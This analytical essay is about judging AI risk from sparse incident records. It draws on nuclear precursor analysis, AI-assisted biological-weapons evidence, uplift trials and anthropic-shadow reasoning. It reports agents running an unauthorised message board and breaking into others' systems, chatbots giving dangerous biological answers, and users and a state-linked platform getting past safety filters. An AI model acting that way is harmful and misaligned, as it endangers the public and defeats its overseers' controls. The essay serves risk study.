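Nuclear engineers also have few accidents to count, so they study partial failures. In 1978, a committee reviewing reactor safety for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recommended analysing possible "precursors" of accidents. After the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania the following year, a second inquiry called for systematic evaluation of operating experience. These recommendations led to the Accident Sequence Precursor Program, which the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains.

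The law requires nuclear plant operators to report certain faults and shutdowns. Reviewers check these reports against a list of warning signs, such as a loss of outside power, and screen out about 85% of the reports. For most of the rest, analysts use a computer model of the plant to calculate how likely damage to the reactor's core was, with the broken parts marked as failed and everything else left at its usual failure rate. An event generally counts as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million. If it is at least one in a thousand, the event is a "significant" precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress.

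In April 2024, a failed gasket caused an oil leak in an emergency diesel generator at the FitzPatrick plant in New York State. Such generators power the safety equipment if the plant loses its connection to the grid. The NRC lists the exposure time as 195 days. These invented figures show roughly how analysts turn such a fault into a probability:

| What would have to happen | Chance |
|---|---|
| The plant loses outside power during the 195 days | 1.6% |
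| The other generators fail too | 0.2% |
| Operators can't restore power in time | 10% |

Multiplying these chances gives a 3.2 in a million chance of an accident. If the generator had been working, an accident would also have required it to fail. If the chance of that is 5%, the chance of an accident is 0.16 in a million. The fault therefore added about 3 in a million, enough to make it a precursor. If the plant had lost outside power during those days, the chance of losing it would be 100%, and the chance of an accident would be 200 in a million.

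The NRC graded the real leak "white", the second lowest of its four levels, meaning it added a risk of between one in a million and one in 100,000 a year. The agency keeps a public database of every precursor since the programme began, and released the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in June. A regulator can therefore see whether reactors are getting closer to accidents, even in decades without an accident.

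The method's weakness is that every probability comes from a model. If the other generators had gaskets from the same faulty batch, the chance that they would also fail would be much higher than 0.2%. An accident that nobody has imagined gets no probability. However, reviewers can flag any event that looks dangerous, and the NRC uses real events to correct its models. The number of precursors also depends on the rules for counting them. Since 1988, for example, the threshold has excluded simple shutdowns in which no safety equipment failed.

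The programme also leaves out security-related reports. This matters for AI because an attacker, unlike a faulty part, can look for a time when two safeguards are down at once. Multiplying ordinary failure rates would then badly understate the danger.

### What an AI version would need

A precursor programme for AI would need companies to report failures that harmed nobody, with details of which safeguards held. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents, according to CybersecAsia. Analysts would also need to model the steps between a failure and a harm, using a measured failure rate for each safeguard. Those rates are worth measuring for reactors, which stay much the same for decades, but a company may replace an AI model before anyone has finished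 measuring the rates for its safeguards.

No regulator or company seems to run such a programme yet, but the Hugging Face breach suggests how one could help. OpenAI's staff noticed the agents' unauthorised message board weeks before the break-in. At that point, precursor analysts would have estimated how likely those agents were to get into somebody else's systems with the safeguards then in place. Even a rough estimate of one in 20 might have prompted a wider investigation in time.

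GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers how future AI systems might lower three barriers to a biological attack: identifying a virus that could cause an epidemic, learning the laboratory skills to make it, and planning the attack without getting caught. It then combines several kinds of evidence to estimate how such systems would affect the risk. This resembles the NRC's model of a plant, except that it starts from hypothetical capabilities instead of an actual failure.

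### What is on record about AI and biological weapons

As of late 2026, there seems to be no public record of a completed biological attack in which AI helped to make or use the weapon. People have carried out biological attacks without AI. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, and GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, cites a count of more than 40 plots and incidents involving ricin, a poison made from castor beans.

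There is plenty of evidence that chatbots have given dangerous answers. In 2025, an AI company hired David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, to test a chatbot before its release, and the chatbot explained how to plan a massacre. His account appeared in a New York Times investigation, republished by the Malaysian newspaper The Star as *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). The Wall Street Journal later found that hundreds of users worldwide had asked chatbots about things like making germs airborne, and that some had received detailed instructions (summarised in Norwegian in Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026)). The companies blocked accounts, but the authorities did not know what had happened, according to Maariv's *ChatGPT נפל בפח הכי פשוט*, in Hebrew.

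Whether the databases are empty depends on what one counts. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) is an entry in AIM based on the experts' tests. It also mentions that police arrested one person for planning an attack after consulting AI, and treats this as "realized harm or at least direct facilitation of harm". By the definitions used here, a foiled plan that hurt nobody is a hazard or a blocked attempt. Someone who searched AIM for biological weapons could therefore report that incidents had begun, even though the number of victims would still be zero.

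### Five cases from Anthropic

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases of scientists using its Claude models for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic says it knows of no private company that had published such evidence before. The earlier lack of reported attempts was therefore partly due to companies not disclosing them.

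| Work | What happened |
|---|---|
| Grant application to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Safeguards blocked the requests; the platform behind them began sending such requests to other companies' models |
| Research on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Safeguards confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mainly clerical help |
| Grant application on how poxviruses evade immunity | Claude Opus 5 drafted it in about an hour |
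| Catalogue and redesign of animal venoms | Largely unimpeded until Anthropic banned the account |
| Redesign of toxins for a national programme | Largely unimpeded until Anthropic banned the accounts |

All five projects could serve medicine as well as weapons. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. It calls the cases evidence that state-linked researchers evade its controls, not that an attack made easier by Claude is imminent. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

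We can't estimate A from these cases, because nobody outside those laboratories knows whether any of the work would have led to harm. The true number could be anything from zero to five. The sample is also skewed. Anthropic notes that people who state their malicious aims openly tend to be unsophisticated, while skilled ones make dangerous work look like normal research.

The chikungunya case is the clearest evidence about a defence. The filter worked, but the platform's operators regained access within days of a ban and sent the risky requests elsewhere. Anthropic's log would record a blocked request even if another company's model then answered it.

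### What the safeguards were based on

Companies added safeguards without waiting for an attack. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added protections against help with biological and other unconventional weapons, and called this a precaution prompted by the model's improving test results. These protections were then mainly meant to stop novices from recreating known weapons. Anthropic says tests clearly showed that its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous research, but that it can't give the same assurance about current models.

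Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. The evidence for the safeguards concerned what models can do and who might want to use them. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites, for example, a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active biological or chemical weapons programmes.

This is a sensible basis for action, since the first clear incident could be an epidemic. But it gives the company no way to measure success. A year without an attack can't show that the filter was necessary, and an incident log doesn't record the harm to a vaccine researcher whose questions go unanswered. The filters are also imperfect. CybersecAsia reports research in which persistent users got past the safety filters of major chatbots in about five conversational turns.

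### Two readings of the same silence

Sceptics point out that people have long predicted chemical and biological attacks. Bergen (2026), in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, calls the record "a History of Hype". After the attacks of September 2001, US Vice President Dick Cheney grew deeply worried about a chemical or biological attack. In 2003 a Saudi cleric gave religious approval for using such weapons on large numbers of American civilians, but no such attack followed. Bergen's subtitle also includes "a Dystopian Future", so the article does not claim that the danger will stay small. *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, reports that quite a few scientists think existing measures are sufficient.

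Worried experts treat the absence of recorded incidents as time to prepare. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, notes that scientists have recently used AI to produce new viruses, and wants several layers of defence in place before anyone shows that AI-enabled weapons work. The Delphi panel had similar fears, estimating a 21% chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks by 2030.

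Some worried observers claim more than the evidence supports. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed Anthropic's report, called its cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work. But Anthropic itself said it could not tell whether the research was legitimate.

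An empty record does little to settle how likely an incident is. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of an AI-assisted biological attack at 0.1% a year and a worried expert puts it at 5%. Someone who considers the two views equally likely, and then sees three years with no recorded attack, should lower their confidence in the expert's view only from 50% to 46%. By the rule of three, it would take about 60 such years to rule out a rate of 5% a year, and AI would have to stay the same throughout.

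Neither side can settle the argument by explaining why no incidents have been recorded. If worried people credit safeguards, they risk making a claim that no evidence could disprove. Sceptics who conclude that there was little danger may be overlooking a defence that worked. The two sides mainly disagree about how many people would try to cause harm and how much AI would help them.

### Testing with the safeguards off

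Experiments can test how much AI would help. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Of these, 77 people chosen at random could use leading AI models without the usual safety filters, while the other 76 had only the ordinary internet (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

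Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). This is some evidence that the models were little help even with the filters off, but there were only nine successes. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the AI could have cut success by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

Other results were more favourable to AI. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. On growing cells, one of the easier tasks, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They ran this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

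One explanation for the low success rate is that laboratory work depends on "tacit knowledge", the skill that comes only from practice. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND tested this by reading the participants' notebooks and conversations. The original analysis recorded 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials for one task, of whom 12 succeeded, which suggests a 21% success rate at the hands-on stage. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that only 29 had used the right materials and method, which raises the rate to as much as 41%. The AI had given many of the others bad advice.

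The 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes, so the trial is poor evidence about current models, even though its results appeared only in February 2026. Novices might still fail at the bench with better advice, and only another trial could show whether they would. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so defenders should not rely on attackers' inexperience.

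Tests like this can show how much a model would help if its safeguards failed or a rival released a similar model without any. That is a large part of the underlying risk, and incident logs don't record it. The tests can't show how many people would try, because the participants were volunteers who didn't want to hurt anybody. The participants also didn't have to find a laboratory, buy materials without arousing suspicion or release anything. In the earlier formula, where harm without a safeguard is T × w, such a trial gives evidence about part of w but none about T.

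When an expert such as Relman tests a model, a frightening transcript shows what knowledge the model contains, but not whether a novice could extract or use it, because the expert knows what to ask next and can recognise a dangerous answer.

### Disasters that would leave nobody to record them

A record could also be empty because anyone who might have kept it is dead. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes history a misleading guide to catastrophes such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. Suppose a catastrophe has a 50% chance of striking a planet over some period, and intelligent life has a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 such planets, 500 escape the catastrophe, and intelligent life survives it on another 50. Only 50 of the 550 planets still inhabited, or 9%, have the catastrophe in their past. Inhabitants who estimated the risk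 from how often the catastrophe appears in these histories would put it at 9% instead of 50%.

Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, disputes that the historical record is biased in this way. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an Effective Altruism Forum post whose author says they are extremely uncertain, makes the objection using the example of a planet whose sky is more likely to be blue if catastrophes are rare. If the inhabitants correct their historical record because their sky is blue, they should also count the blue sky as evidence that catastrophes are rare, and the two corrections cancel out.

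The same reasoning applies to survival. Compare the 1,000 dangerous planets with 1,000 safer ones, where the catastrophe has only a 10% chance of striking:

| | Dangerous planets | Safer planets |
|---|---|---|
| Never struck | 500 | 900 |
| Struck, but life survived | 50 | 10 |
| Inhabited | 550 | 910 |
| Share of inhabited planets never struck | 91% | 99% |

A clean history is evidence of safety here, because 900 of the 1,400 inhabited planets with clean histories belong to the safer group. The inhabitants would have reached the same answer by comparing a 90% chance of escape with a 50% one, without considering which planets are inhabited. The last row alone shows hardly any evidence of safety because it leaves out the fact that inhabited planets are more often safer ones.

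This reply depends on treating one's own existence as evidence, which philosophers dispute. *Against Anthropic Shadow* responds that the original argument works only if we compare ourselves with a particular set of possible observers, and that a conclusion so sensitive to the choice of set deserves little weight. The dispute matters less in practice for AI than for asteroids, because we have no long record of AI catastrophes, or of their absence, from which to estimate a rate.
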